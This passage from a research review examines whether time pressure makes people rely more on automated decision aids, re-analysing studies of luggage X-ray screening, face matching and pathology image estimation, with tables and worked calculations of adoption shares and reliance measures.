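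They did not vary time pressure, but their result shows how much room there is for it to improve accuracy and how large a change in behaviour that would take. Suppose a screener is right 80% of the time alone and settles disagreements with a 93% reliable aid by coin flip. Assisted accuracy is then 86.5%. If time pressure cuts unaided accuracy to 70%, the screener has to side with the aid in 72% of disagreements to stay at 86.5%. Siding with it in 65% of disagreements, up from 50%, would be a substantial increase in reliance, but accuracy would still fall to 85%. An experiment can therefore find no benefit from time pressure even when it has made people rely on the aid more.

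### Advice before or after the inspection

In *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids*, Tobias Rieger and Dietrich Manzey (2020) report the most direct test of whether the aerial results extend to luggage. Every participant in their two experiments inspected X-rays under both a 4.5-second and a 9-second limit. Some worked alone, some had a highly reliable aid and some had one of low reliability. The advice came before the inspection in the first experiment and after it in the second.

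When the advice came before the inspection, time pressure lowered performance whether or not people had an aid. When the inspection came first, time pressure lowered the performance of people working alone but not of those with either aid. Time pressure didn't improve anyone's overall performance in either experiment, and people with an aid mostly did worse than the aid would have done alone.

In the second experiment, people may have relied more on the aid when hurried, but an aid gives some protection even if they don't. People who defer to it in half of all disagreements lose only half as much from haste as those working alone. This holds however accurate the aid is, which would help to explain why a poor aid protected people as well as a good one. The remaining loss may have been too small to detect. Alternatively, people may have deferred more often under pressure, by enough to cancel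 the loss but not enough to produce a gain. Overall performance can't distinguish between these explanations.

It's less obvious why advice that came first gave no protection. The same arithmetic should apply to anyone who combines an impression of the bag with a recommendation, in either order. Perhaps people who see the advice first treat the inspection as the real task and think little about the advice once they start looking, while people who get it after a rushed inspection know how unsure they are and need the help. The order made little difference in Boskemper and colleagues' results, so it may matter mainly when time is short. Rieger and Manzey also changed the order between experiments, not within one, so their two groups of participants may have differed in other ways. Other researchers have tested the timing of advice more directly.

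### Searching a bag through a small window

The luggage experiment by Rieger and colleagues, the one with coloured borders, recorded how people searched as well as what they answered. Each X-ray appeared in full for a fifth of a second and then turned grey. Participants used the mouse to move a small rectangle that uncovered about 6% of the image at a time, and each part turned grey again when the rectangle moved on. The computer logged how much of the image they had uncovered before they answered.

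Forty-eight people without screening experience took part. Half had 5 seconds per bag and half had 10. Each person inspected 120 bags with the aid and 120 without it. Half of the bags contained a gun or a knife.

The aid was right 85% of the time, but its "no threat" messages were much more reliable than its "threat" messages. In each block of 60 bags, it wrongly flagged 8 of the 30 harmless bags and missed 1 of the 30 that contained a weapon. A "threat" message was therefore right in 29 of 37 cases (78%), and a "no threat" message in 22 of 23 (96%). Rieger and colleagues deliberately made false alarms more common than misses, since designers of real warning systems prefer them. As a result, each participant saw only two misses in the whole experiment, both near the end of a block. That is too few to show whether people under time pressure are more likely to clear a bag containing a weapon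 after a wrong "no threat" message.

The table below shows the main results. The left two columns are averaged over bags with and without the aid, and the right two are averaged over both time limits.

| | 10 seconds | 5 seconds | Unaided | With aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90.4% | 83.7% | 88.3% | 86.3% |
| Sensitivity | 2.81 | 1.96 | No significant difference | No significant difference |
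| Response criterion | −0.244 | −0.048 | −0.101 | −0.204 |
| Extra share of image uncovered when the bag was harmless | 22.7 points | 16.8 points | 22.0 points | 18.0 points |
| Extra response time when the bag was harmless | 3.4 s | 1.5 s | 2.8 s | 2.3 s |
| Share of image uncovered per second | 11.3% | 14.7% | No significant difference | No significant difference |

People under pressure searched about 30% faster. They also stopped sooner on harmless bags, where a search ends only when the person gives up. Searching faster made them less accurate, by 9.4 points on bags that contained a weapon and 4.0 points on harmless bags. Their criterion also rose, meaning that they wanted more evidence before calling something a threat. Part of that shift may have come from counting missing answers as "no threat".

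The aid made people slightly less accurate. The averages imply that they found about 90% of the weapons with or without it, but that it lowered their accuracy on harmless bags from about 87% to 83%, because they followed some of its false alarms. The red border did not show where the weapon was, and people who would have missed the weapon without the aid seem to have missed it anyway, or to have doubted the warning when they found nothing.

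None of these effects of the aid depended on the time limit. Rieger and colleagues report "no evidence for an increased dependence" on it under high time pressure. Hua and colleagues, introducing their face-matching experiment, write that luggage studies have found higher reliance under higher time pressure. Rieger and colleagues' result does not fit that general claim. Hua and colleagues cite the two experiments from 2020 but not this one.

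### How strong is the negative result?

Overall accuracy could not have shown much about reliance on the aid, because hurried participants working alone were right about as often as the aid was, roughly 85% of the time. A person who always follows an equally accurate aid when they disagree scores the same as one who never does, so reliance could have doubled under pressure without changing average accuracy.

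The criterion and the search records are better evidence of reliance. People who follow an overcautious aid become more inclined to answer "threat". If hurried participants had followed it more, it should have shifted their criterion further than that of participants with more time, but Rieger and colleagues found no sign of this. The aid also did not shorten hurried participants' searches more than those of the others. It did lead people to stop searching harmless bags earlier, which is a form of reliance, but this happened whether they had 5 seconds or 10.

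Two features of the analysis weaken the conclusion. Each person worked under only one time limit, so the analysis compared separate groups of 24 and 21 people and would have missed a modest difference. It also excluded three people from the hurried group because, in the second half of the experiment, they either gave no answers or answered without uncovering any of the image. They may have stopped caring. But half of all participants had the aid in the second half, and someone who relied on it completely would also answer without looking. Excluding these three people may have removed the most extreme cases of reliance.

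Time pressure did seem to make people rely more on where weapons usually appeared. In each half of the experiment, 70% of the weapons were in the same quarter of the image, which participants could learn from experience. With 10 seconds, they were equally accurate wherever the weapon was. With 5 seconds, they were 4.8 points more accurate when it was in the usual place. Rieger and colleagues suggest that time pressure encourages this kind of shortcut. But both groups uncovered less of the image before answering when the weapon was in its usual place, so everyone may have started searching there, with only the 5-second group running out of time for the rest. Either way, people short of time used what they had learned about the bags, and there is no sign that they also relied more on the aid.

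### Was the aid too weak or the task too easy?

Rieger and colleagues offer several reasons why they did not find what Rice had found. One is that the aid was no better than the people using it. This is clearly true for participants with 10 seconds, whose sensitivity was 2.81, compared with 2.59 for the aid alone, so they had little reason to defer to it.

It is only partly right for participants with 5 seconds. Their sensitivity was 1.96, well below the aid's, and they matched its percentage correct only because it flagged so many harmless bags. With the same sensitivity but a neutral criterion, the aid would have been right about 90% of the time. A hurried screener could have exploited the aid's bias toward flagging bags by accepting nearly every "no threat" at once and spending the full 5 seconds on flagged bags. But nobody told participants how reliable each message was, and they had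 only 120 bags to learn this from.

The weakness of the aid is probably not the whole explanation for the missing benefit. In the 2020 experiments, time pressure still lowered performance when the aid was highly reliable and gave its advice first, the same order as here. In their later medical search task, Rieger and Manzey found that a highly reliable aid did prevent the loss, but the combined sensitivity of person and aid stayed below that of the aid alone.

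How much an aid can help depends on how sensitive it is compared with its user. Zhou (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, gave students 9 seconds per image in a simulation of subway security, with aids that were right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time. When the aid simply labelled each image "danger" or "safe" and put a red rectangle around anything suspicious, the joint sensitivity of student and aid exceeded the aid's own by about 70%, 41% and 11% respectively. The joint sensitivities work out at 1.8, 2.4 and 2.8. Zhou puts the sensitivity of most students working alone at about 2, so the 70% aid probably gave them no help and the 90% aid probably helped them a good deal.

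Each level had only six students, and Zhou had excluded one person for being less accurate than the aid, which biases the comparison in the students' favour. Even so, the students beat a 90% reliable aid, whereas Rieger and Manzey's participants mostly did worse than theirs. The red rectangle may explain the difference, because it let the students check a warning without searching the whole bag.

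The ease of the task is a better explanation than the weakness of the aid, and it fits what Tunstall and Rice found with easy targets. Rieger and colleagues chose guns and knives seen from an easy angle with little covering them, though the bags were cluttered. Unaided participants were right 88% of the time, and people who do that well alone can gain little by deferring, even to a much better aid. This explains why time pressure produced no gain in performance, but not why the search records show no extra reliance, unless people also noticed that they were coping and saw no need for help.

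### Was there enough time pressure?

The remaining explanation is that Rice and colleagues applied much stronger time pressure, which may have forced their participants to depend on the aid. But the 5-second limit still lowered accuracy by almost 7 points, more than the shortest display did in the face-matching experiment. People with a 10-second limit took about 3 seconds when the bag contained a weapon and about 6.5 seconds when it was harmless. A 5-second limit therefore left enough time for most searches of bags with weapons but cut short searches of harmless bags.

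Perhaps people rely more on an aid only when they have too little time to inspect the case usefully. In 5 seconds they can still look around, and may prefer to, but in half a second they have little except the aid to go on. If so, reliance would jump once the time fell below some limit instead of rising gradually, and experiments with moderate deadlines would miss the effect.

Liechty's (2019) doctoral dissertation, *The Effect of Differing Degrees of Automation and Reliability*, comes close to testing this. Participants saw each bag for 250, 500, 1,000, 2,000 or 3,000 milliseconds before a jumble of other X-rays covered it to prevent a helpful afterimage. They then had as long as they liked to say whether the bag had contained a knife. Thirty participants worked with aids that were right 90% of the time, and another 30 with aids that were right 60% of the time. They all knew in advance how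 accurate their aids were.

Each person inspected 200 bags alone, 200 with a decision aid and 200 with a spatial aid. The decision aid put a green frame around the image for "pass" or a red one for "stop". The spatial aid drew a yellow circle around the area most likely to hide a knife. The circle appeared on harmless bags as well, so it showed where to look but not whether to stop the bag.

Sensitivity rose steeply with viewing time. Both 90% reliable aids improved it by about the same amount at every duration, so they helped no more when people saw the bag for a quarter of a second than when they saw it for three seconds. Liechty calculated a Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the data, and found the results about twelve times more likely if the benefit was constant than if it varied with viewing time.

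This result is surprising and counts against the idea of a sudden jump. Even if people were equally ready to defer after brief and longer displays, the aid should have helped more with the brief ones. Suppose someone is right 65% of the time after a glimpse and 85% after a longer look, and in both cases defers to a 90% reliable aid in half of all disagreements. Sensitivity then rises by 0.74 after the glimpse, from 0.77 to 1.51, but only by 0.23 after the longer look, from 2.07 to 2.30. For the benefit to be equal, the person would have to defer in a smaller share of disagreements after the glimpse, whereas the general claim predicts a larger share.

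One possible reason is that the frame was on the screen only as long as the bag. In a quarter of a second, people may have been too focused on the image to notice the frame's colour and follow its advice. Rice's participants may have had more time to take in the advice, and those of Hua and colleagues certainly did, because they had no deadline for answering.

Liechty also fitted a curve to each person's results to estimate separately how quickly sensitivity grew with viewing time and the level at which it would eventually settle. Neither aid changed how quickly sensitivity grew. The spatial aid raised the final level from 2.39 without an aid to 2.98, while the decision aid's 2.62 was not reliably different from the unaided level. If people had used the aids as a substitute for looking, the benefit should have been greatest at the shortest viewing times. The spatial aid's yellow circle seems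 instead to have helped them make better use of the time they had.

With the 60% reliable aids, sensitivity was the same as without help at every duration. Liechty concludes that people partly or wholly ignored such poor advice. They apparently did so even after the briefest displays, whereas hurried participants in the aerial experiments did worse with an unreliable aid. Knowing from the start that the aid was only 60% reliable probably made it easier to disregard. After a quarter of a second, people's own judgments may also have been so close to guesses that following the aid would hardly have hurt their performance.

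## Experiments on face matching

Early experiments on time pressure in face matching involved no automated aid, and they usually found a small loss of accuracy. In the first experiment by Bindemann and colleagues, students whose time targets shortened during the task scored 87% with 10 seconds per pair and 84% with 2 seconds. Those whose targets lengthened scored 83% with 2 seconds and 90% with 10. In a second experiment, each group kept a single target throughout. Accuracy was about 85% with either 4 or 2 seconds and dropped to 75% only with 1 second. Six of the 20 participants in the 1-second group failed to meet that target over the whole session.

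Those photographs were easy to compare because everyone faced the camera with a neutral expression in good light. Fysh and Bindemann made the task more like passport control by replacing one photograph in each pair with a student identity card picture taken at least three months earlier and by making pairs of different people rare. Accuracy was now lower with targets of 4 and 2 seconds than with 10, and at 2 seconds participants spotted only 58% of the pairs that showed different people. The length of the session mattered at least as much. Over five blocks, accuracy fell from 74% to 53% on pairs of different people and rose from 66% to 81% on pairs of the same person, because participants increasingly answered "same".

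Experiments with fixed display times give similar results. Hua and colleagues report that Özbek and Bindemann found an accuracy of about 60% when faces appeared for a fifth of a second, but close to 90% when they appeared for 2 seconds, which was no worse than with unlimited viewing. Two seconds is therefore enough for easy pairs but too short for some hard ones.

These small losses limit how much more useful an aid can become under time pressure. If haste lowers someone's unaided accuracy by 5 percentage points and they side with the aid in half of all disagreements, their gain from the aid grows by only 2.5 points. An experiment has to be fairly large to detect an increase that small.

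### What people do with an accurate aid

Carragher and Hancock (2022), in *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks*, ran five experiments without a time limit. Participants judged 84 pairs of faces without help and then another 84 with the computer's answer shown in a line of text below the question. The answers came from a real face recognition network. It had made no errors on this test, so the researchers reversed its answer on a few pairs. In most of the experiments, these were the pairs that had been hardest for it to classify.

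The table shows the average results. The last column is calculated from those averages, using the formula for assisted accuracy from the theory of extra mistakes. It is the participants' gain divided by the gain they would have made by always following the aid.

| Aid | Unaided accuracy | Assisted accuracy | Aid-alone accuracy | Implied adoption share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 75.5% | 83.5% | 97.6% | 36% |
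| Answer with a similarity score | 76.2% | 86.6% | 97.6% | 49% |
| Accuracy known to participants | 76.6% | 84.0% | 92.9% | 45% |
| Accuracy not known | 74.3% | 81.2% | 92.9% | 37% |
| Errors on pairs that people find easy | 75.3% | 82.9% | 90.5% | 50% |
| Errors on pairs that people find hard | 76.5% | 83.1% | 90.5% | 47% |
| Poor aid, accuracy known | 73.9% | 73.6% | 54.8% | 2% |
| Poor aid, accuracy not known | 76.0% | 75.0% | 54.8% | 4% |

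With accurate aids, participants improved by 7 to 10 points but still scored 7 to 14 points below the aid. Control groups that never saw the aid's answers hardly changed between the two halves, so practice doesn't explain the improvement. Showing the similarity score, from which participants could have seen when the aid's answer was borderline, made no significant difference.

In *Benchmarking automation-aided performance in a forensic face matching task*, Bartlett, Carragher and colleagues reanalysed these data against a series of statistical models of collaboration, as Bartlett and McCarley had done for speckled images. The implied adoption shares put every group with an accurate aid at or somewhat below the coin-flip rule. Unhurried people matching faces therefore leave about as much of the aid's help unused as unhurried people searching bags for knives.

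However, participants with the poor aid ignored it almost completely, even when they knew only that it was right on "most" trials. They got no feedback, so they must have noticed that its answers conflicted with what they could plainly see. They could also look for as long as they liked. In the aerial surveillance experiments, people short of time did worse with an unreliable aid. Hua and colleagues gave their hurried participants only an accurate aid, so their experiment can't show whether time pressure makes people worse at recognising a bad face-matching aid.

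Participants did give way more readily on difficult pairs. When the aid was right, accuracy rose most on the pairs that people found hardest alone, with a correlation of −0.70 between a pair's unaided accuracy and its improvement. That alone proves little, as Carragher and Hancock acknowledge, because a pair that most people get wrong has more room to improve. (The control group showed a correlation of −0.36 without any help.)

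Wrong advice gives a cleaner test of whether difficulty makes people rely more on the aid. In the last experiment, one version of the aid made its errors on pairs that people alone got right about 96% of the time, and the other on pairs they got right about 45% of the time. Wrong advice lowered accuracy more on the hard pairs. If people had abandoned right answers equally often on both kinds, it would have lowered accuracy more than twice as much on the easy pairs, where there were more right answers to lose. Extra mistakes can't explain the larger drop on the hard pairs, so people were more willing to accept advice when the faces were difficult. The experiment doesn't show whether time pressure has the same effect, since time pressure makes every pair slightly harder instead of making a few pairs very hard.

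### Faces shown for 2, 5 or 10 seconds

Hua and colleagues recruited 129 adults in the United States through an online research platform. Each participant judged 78 pairs of unfamiliar faces from two established tests, and half of the pairs showed the same person. The pairs were divided into three equally difficult sets of 26, one for each viewing time, and the researchers varied which set was shown at which time across participants. Because every participant was tested at all three viewing times, the comparison between times was not affected by differences in ability between groups.

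The aid again used answers from a real network that had made no errors on the test. To lower the aid's accuracy to 92.3%, the researchers reversed the network's answers on the six pairs closest to its decision threshold. The aid made two errors at each viewing time, one on a pair showing the same person and one on a pair showing different people.

They preregistered three predictions, meaning they recorded them publicly before collecting data. They expected the aid to help more under greater time pressure, people to accept more of its errors, and assisted accuracy to stay below 92.3% at every viewing time.

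The first and third predictions held. Averaged over all viewing times, accuracy rose from 65.3% before the advice to 78.9% after it. Assisted accuracy was 79.8% when the faces had been visible for 10 seconds, 79.3% for 5 seconds and 77.6% for 2 seconds, all well below the aid's own accuracy. The gain was significantly larger at 2 seconds than at 10, but neither gain differed significantly from the gain at 5. A second analysis, using a sensitivity measure that accounts for confidence ratings, gave the same result.

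Participants also changed their answers more often when they had less time. The switch rate was 14.79% at 10 seconds, 16.96% at 5 and 17.73% at 2. The rates at 5 and 2 seconds both differed from the rate at 10 seconds but not from each other. This analysis was exploratory, and it is the main basis for the claim that time pressure increased reliance.

### How often did participants give way?

The aid determined more of the final answers, so reliance rose in that sense. Hua and colleagues acknowledge that hurried participants had more opportunity to switch because they made more mistakes, but don't report how much of the increase this explains.

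The published averages allow an estimate of the adoption share. For each viewing time, the paper gives the mean of unaided and assisted accuracy, so unaided accuracy is twice that mean minus assisted accuracy. At 2 seconds, unaided accuracy is 2 × 70.2 − 77.6 = 62.8%, and the gain with the aid is 14.8 points. Always following the aid would have gained 29.5 points, so the adoption share is 14.8 / 29.5 = 0.50.

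| | 10 seconds | 5 seconds | 2 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided accuracy (calculated) | 67.6% | 65.5% | 62.8% |
| Assisted accuracy (published) | 79.8% | 79.3% | 77.6% |
| Gain from the aid | 12.2 points | 13.8 points | 14.8 points |
| Gain if a coin had settled every disagreement | 12.4 points | 13.4 points | 14.8 points |
| Adoption share implied by the gain | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Switch rate (published) | 14.79% | 16.96% | 17.73% |
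| Estimated share of cases with a disagreement | 35% | 37% | 39% |
| Adoption share implied by the switch rate | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |

A person who flipped a coin whenever they disagreed with the aid, with or without time pressure, would have shown almost exactly the published gains. The aid could therefore have helped more under time pressure even if people used it the same way.

The switch rates fit this explanation less neatly. If we estimate disagreements with the aid by assuming that participants' errors were independent of the aid's, extra disagreements account for about 1.7 of the 2.9 points by which the switch rate rose from the 10-second to the 2-second condition. The rest would mean that the adoption share rose from 0.42 to 0.45. The estimate of the adoption share based on switch rates differs from the one based on the gain because a switch to a wrong answer raises the switch rate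 but reduces the gain.

So the averages are compatible with no rise in willingness or a small one, but hard to reconcile with a large one. In both estimates the share is slightly higher at 5 seconds than at 2, so neither shows it rising steadily as time gets shorter.

These results are calculated from group means, which can hide patterns in the individual answers. Hua and colleagues have made their data public, and the answers to individual face pairs could settle most of the remaining questions. They make it possible to count the actual disagreements at each viewing time, and how many ended with the aid's answer, without assuming independence. There should be about 1,100 to 1,300 disagreements per viewing time, enough to detect a shift of roughly six percentage points in the adoption share but probably not one of three.

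A group average of 0.50 could mean that everyone followed the aid about half the time, or that some people almost always followed it and others almost never did. The same data could show which of these happened.

### Following the aid into its errors

The second prediction failed, because the drop in accuracy after participants saw a wrong answer from the aid was not significantly larger under greater time pressure (p = 0.29). Hua and colleagues point out that the aid was wrong on only two pairs per viewing time, and that the averages differed in the predicted direction. As a share of participants' initial accuracy on these pairs, the drop was 31.1% at 10 seconds, 45.3% at 5 and 44.4% at 2.

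Almost every change of answer in the experiment moved towards the aid, so the percentage fall in accuracy on these pairs is practically the adoption share for wrong advice, meaning the share of right first answers that people gave up because the aid contradicted them. The significance test, however, compared falls in percentage points. Hurried participants had fewer right first answers to give up, so their accuracy could fall by a similar number of points even if they had become more willing to accept a wrong recommendation.

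An increase from 31% to 44% would be large, but it is based on very few decisions. The confidence tables contain 138 switches to a wrong answer in the whole experiment. Together with the percentage falls, this implies that participants initially got about 45% of these pairs right, compared with about 67% of the others. They therefore had only 100 to 150 right answers to lose at each viewing time. The difference between the longest and shortest displays is just fifteen or twenty switches, all on the same six pairs of faces.

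The aid failed on pairs that people also found difficult, because the researchers had placed its errors where the real network was least certain. A person checking the aid would have missed more than half of its errors even without seeing its answer, and people who saw the answer missed closer to three quarters.

### An easier test

Hua and colleagues had already run a preregistered experiment with the same aim but different faces, taken from the short version of the Glasgow Face Matching Test 2. The average results were in the predicted direction, but the effects were not significant despite a large sample. They attributed this to unexpectedly high accuracy without the aid, which left the aid few errors to correct, and chose harder faces for the second experiment.

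*The Effects of Making Independent Judgements and Time Pressure on Human Use* (2023), an honours thesis from the University of Adelaide, reports a similar experiment with 56 psychology students. It took its faces from the same Glasgow test and used the same viewing times, aid accuracy and order of answers as the later experiment. Students were right 84.5% of the time alone and 89.1% with the aid. The switch rate didn't differ significantly between viewing times (7.14% at 10 seconds, 6.73% at 5 and 8.24% at 2). Time pressure didn't significantly reduce overall accuracy, though students did worse under pressure on pairs of different people.

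High accuracy is a fair explanation for why the gain from the aid didn't grow. The students were only 7.8 percentage points less accurate than the aid. If someone chose at random between their own answer and the aid's, a 2-point drop in their unaided accuracy would increase their gain from the aid by only 1 point.

It is a weaker explanation for the flat switch rate. If the students' errors were independent of the aid's, they disagreed with the aid in about 21% of cases. If the 2-second display had made them switch to the aid's answer in an extra fifth of those disagreements, the switch rate would have risen by about 4 points, from 7% to 11%. The actual rise was about 1 point. The thesis experiment was small, but it would probably have detected a 4-point rise.

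Together, the experiments suggest that time pressure increases the benefit of the aid only when it makes people less accurate. With the harder faces, time pressure lowered unaided accuracy by nearly 5 points, and the aid helped more. The thesis, which used an easier test, found no significant drop in accuracy and no significant change in switching. Extra mistakes alone would produce this pattern. If people had relied on the aid more simply because they felt rushed, the easier test should have shown that too.

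### Unsure people defer more

Participants deferred to the aid far more often when they lacked confidence, so they were not choosing at random in individual cases. Part of that difference arises because people make more mistakes when guessing. Hua and colleagues' published confidence tables allow a rough correction for this, again assuming independent errors.

| First answer | Right before advice | Estimated disagreements | Switch rate | Implied adoption share |
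|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess | 57.1% | 44% | 30.0% | 68% |
| Probably | 63.2% | 39% | 16.0% | 41% |
| Definitely | 73.9% | 30% | 6.7% | 22% |

The gap shrinks from more than fourfold to about threefold, but it doesn't go away.

Participants also overrated their strong opinions. When a participant who had answered "definitely" disagreed with the aid, the aid was right about four times in five, but the participant followed its advice only about one time in five. Participants became more certain when the aid agreed with them. The share of "definitely" answers rose from 34% before the advice to 44% after it, while the share of guesses hardly changed.

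Even if haste made people less sure, its effect on deference could be small. If a shorter display had changed one in ten of all first answers from "definitely" to "guess", the overall adoption share would have risen only from about 44% to 49%, based on the figures in the table. Hua and colleagues describe confidence ratings as relatively similar across viewing times, but the ratings could contain a smaller shift of this kind, which would be enough to explain the small rise that the switch rates don't rule out.

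Participants may also not have noticed how much a short display reduced their accuracy. Someone who loses 5 points of accuracy but feels as sure as before would see no reason to rely more on the aid, even though doing so would help. Researchers could test this by telling participants how accurate the aid is and how accurate they themselves are at each viewing time.

In the thesis data, students who had answered "definitely" moved towards the aid in only 2.8% of cases when it was right, but in 43.2% when it was wrong. For students who had guessed, the figures were 41.0% and 47.1%. As *The Effects of Making Independent Judgements and Time Pressure on Human Use* partly acknowledges, confident students had far more opportunity to move when the aid was wrong. They often disagreed with wrong advice but usually agreed with right advice, and someone who is definitely sure and agrees with the aid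 can't move any further on the scale. The confidence measure can therefore mislead, by making wrong advice look uniquely persuasive to confident people.

### Masked faces

Hiding part of a face makes matching harder without adding time pressure. In *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*, Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022) showed volunteers 12 pairs of faces, each labelled "same person" or "different people", supposedly by an algorithm. For some volunteers, a digital mask covered the lower part of the right-hand face. There was no time limit, and people took 10 to 14 seconds per question on average. In the first of two studies, with 150 volunteers, accuracy was about 80% without masks and between 63% and 70% with them.

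Masks more than doubled the influence of the labels on the volunteers' ratings. Extra mistakes by the volunteers can't explain this, because the labels were random. A label that is right half the time will contradict a person in half of all cases, however well that person sees the faces. Random labels therefore avoid the problem that makes the time-pressure experiment hard to interpret.

With random labels, the adoption share equals the difference between how often people answer "same" when the label says "same" and how often they do so when it doesn't. Averaged over both kinds of pair, that difference was 6 percentage points without masks and about 14 with them. Nearly all of the increase came from pairs of different people, where wrongly answering "same" is the more dangerous mistake for a border officer. The "same person" label raised the share of volunteers who made that mistake from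 13% to 33% with masks, and from 16% to 21% without them.

A harder task can make people more willing to follow advice about faces, as Carragher and Hancock's results with difficult pairs also suggest. The volunteers rated their confidence no lower with masks than without. Confidence may play no part in the effect, or the label, which was in view when they gave their ratings, may have restored some of the certainty the mask took away. Hua and colleagues avoided this ambiguity by recording a first answer before showing the aid's.

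Several things might explain why masks clearly affected willingness while short displays had little or no effect. The volunteers in the first mask study did not know how accurate the algorithm was. In the second study, with 497 people, Barragan and colleagues gave the accuracy as either 65% or 95%, and found that making people aware of possible errors reduced the extra influence that masks had given the labels. Participants in the time-pressure experiment knew from the start that their aid would be wrong on 7.7% of pairs, which may have made them more careful. However, disclosing the aid's accuracy made no significant difference in Carragher and Hancock's experiments, where the faces were unmasked.

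The amount of lost information may matter more. Masks lowered accuracy by about 13 points, whereas cutting the display from 10 seconds to 2 lowered it by less than 5. People may defer more readily only when they notice that they have little information, and after a 2-second look they may still feel competent. Showing the faces for half a second or less, with the same aid and a first answer before the advice, would come closer to the difficulty of matching masked faces.

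## Experiments on medical images

The claim that time pressure makes people rely more on medical aids rests mainly on two studies. In one, participants used an aid to search a simulated medical image for letters. Only the other, in which working pathologists estimated how much of a tissue sample was tumour, involved medical judgment.

### Letters in a simulated scan

Rieger and Manzey's medical search study, published online in 2022 and in print in 2024, consists of two experiments in which participants looked for target letters, either alone or with a highly reliable aid. Everyone worked under both low and high time pressure, which varied from image to image in the first experiment and between blocks of images in the second. As in the luggage task with coloured borders, participants uncovered the image with the mouse, so the researchers could record how much they searched.

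Both experiments gave the same results. High pressure lowered the sensitivity of people working alone but not of people with the aid. Participants searched less under high pressure, and also when they had the aid. People using the aid were less sensitive than the aid alone at both levels of pressure.

The aid's protection doesn't seem to depend on a routine, such as accepting every recommendation, because the result held for both schedules. People can settle into a routine during a long block, and the aerial surveillance experiments suggest that it can outlast the pressure that started it. A routine is harder to maintain when the pressure changes with every image.

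It is less clear that pressure made people rely on the aid more. As in the luggage experiments, when the aid is excellent, pressure may reduce accuracy too little for an experiment to detect, even if people defer to the aid no more often than before. Rieger and Manzey take the reduced searching as a sign that participants followed the aid without checking it thoroughly. That reasonably explains the difference between working with and without the aid, but a deadline also shortens searches when there is no aid, so pressure increased reliance only if the aid reduced searching by more under high pressure.

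This task is a general tool for studying attention, and little about it is medical except the look of the image. Anyone who can read will recognise the target when they see it, whereas a radiologist can look straight at a tumour and take it for normal tissue. Radiologists also know where disease tends to appear. *A global and local perspective of interruption frequency* (2022), from the same university, used a simulated medical search task to study interruptions, with 150 participants who had to break off their search to classify numbers.

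The letter experiments do capture one decision that people reading real medical images face, which is when to stop looking. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) describes a study of 60 mammograms. The aid had missed the problem in 14 of them, and on such cases radiologists working without the aid had 32% higher sensitivity than those using it. The study did not vary time pressure, but it suggests that misleading reassurance affects professionals too. The letter experiments are best grouped with the luggage experiments because they provide evidence about visual search but little about diagnosis.

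### Pathologists with a countdown

Some DNA tests on tumours work only if enough of the cells in the sample are tumour cells. Pathologists therefore estimate the percentage, usually after a brief look. If they overestimate it, the test may miss a mutation and the patient may get the wrong treatment.

In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (2024), Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues asked 28 professionals to make this estimate for 20 images of stained tissue. Twenty-five were pathologists, and more than half of the group had over 15 years of experience. They assessed every image without an aid and, after a two-week break, assessed the same images again with one. In each round, half of the images came with a 10-second countdown.

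Earlier studies gave good reason to be unsure what the experiments would find. The researchers cite Rice's aerial surveillance work as evidence that people rely more on aids under time pressure, and Rieger and Manzey's luggage experiments as evidence that they rely on them less.

The aid was a real cell detector that the researchers had trained on only one of the three image collections they used, so it was very accurate on about half of the images but made large errors on many of the others. It displayed a typical tumour cell and a typical cell of another kind next to its percentage, and participants could switch on coloured dots that marked all the cells it had detected.

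*When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* used a time limit of 10 seconds, the average time of the fastest pilot participant. The researchers had first calculated that a person needs about 7 seconds just to take in an image and enter a number, but pilot participants found this too short. After three quarters of the countdown, the tissue and the aid's output blurred. People could still answer after time ran out, which avoided the problem of the luggage study, where a missing answer counted as "no threat".

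The table gives the main results from all three papers on this experiment. Errors are distances from the true percentage, in percentage points.

| | No countdown | Countdown |
|---|---|---|
| Average error without the aid | 13.6 | 15.3 |
| Average error with the aid | 11.7 | 12.2 |
| Reliance score (0 to 1) | 0.49 | 0.55 |
| Weight of the aid's estimate | 0.41 | 0.48 |
| Weight of the person's first estimate | 0.57 | 0.50 |
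| Right answers overturned by wrong advice | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
| Average error in those 19 cases | 19.4 | 27.8 |

The aid reduced the average error by 1.8 points without the countdown and by 3.1 points with it, but the difference between these reductions was not statistically significant (p = 0.46). The countdown made unaided estimates only modestly worse, by less than 2 points, which was just significant in a one-sided test.

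### Measuring reliance on a number

With a yes-or-no answer, people either switch or they don't. With a percentage, they can move part of the way. Suppose a pathologist first estimates 30%, the aid estimates 50%, and the pathologist's final answer is 40%. Rosbach and colleagues score this as

reliance = |final − first| ÷ (|final − aid| + |final − first|)

which gives 10 ÷ (10 + 10) = 0.5. A score of 0 means that the person didn't move at all, and 1 means that they ended on the aid's figure.

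This score ignores direction, as *Stuck on Suggestions* acknowledges. If the pathologist moves away from the aid and ends at 20%, the score is still 0.25. A simpler measure, the weight of advice, keeps the direction. It is

weight of advice = (final − first) ÷ (aid − first)

and comes to −0.5 in the same case. But it has no value when the first estimate equals the aid's, and it can become extreme when the two are close.

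The two-week gap creates a more serious problem. People rarely give exactly the same estimate twice, and the formula counts any change as reliance. Suppose a pathologist never looks at the aid, and the first estimate, the second estimate and the aid's estimate are equally accurate and have independent errors. The second estimate is then as likely to fall nearer the aid's as nearer the first, so the average reliance score is 0.5 even though the aid had no influence.

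The experiment was close to these conditions. The aid's figure was closer to the truth than the participant's first estimate in 297 cases and further from it in 234. But real people repeat some of their own mistakes, so someone who ignored the aid would probably score below 0.5. The experiment can't show how far below, because no group made both estimates without the aid.

The weights in the table have the same weakness. They come from a statistical model that predicts each person's final estimate from their first estimate and the aid's. All three estimates correlate with the true percentage, which the model leaves out, so the model would give the aid a positive weight even if nobody had looked at the aid's estimate. The smaller errors in the second round are better evidence that the aid influenced people, although seeing the images a second time could also have reduced everyone's errors.

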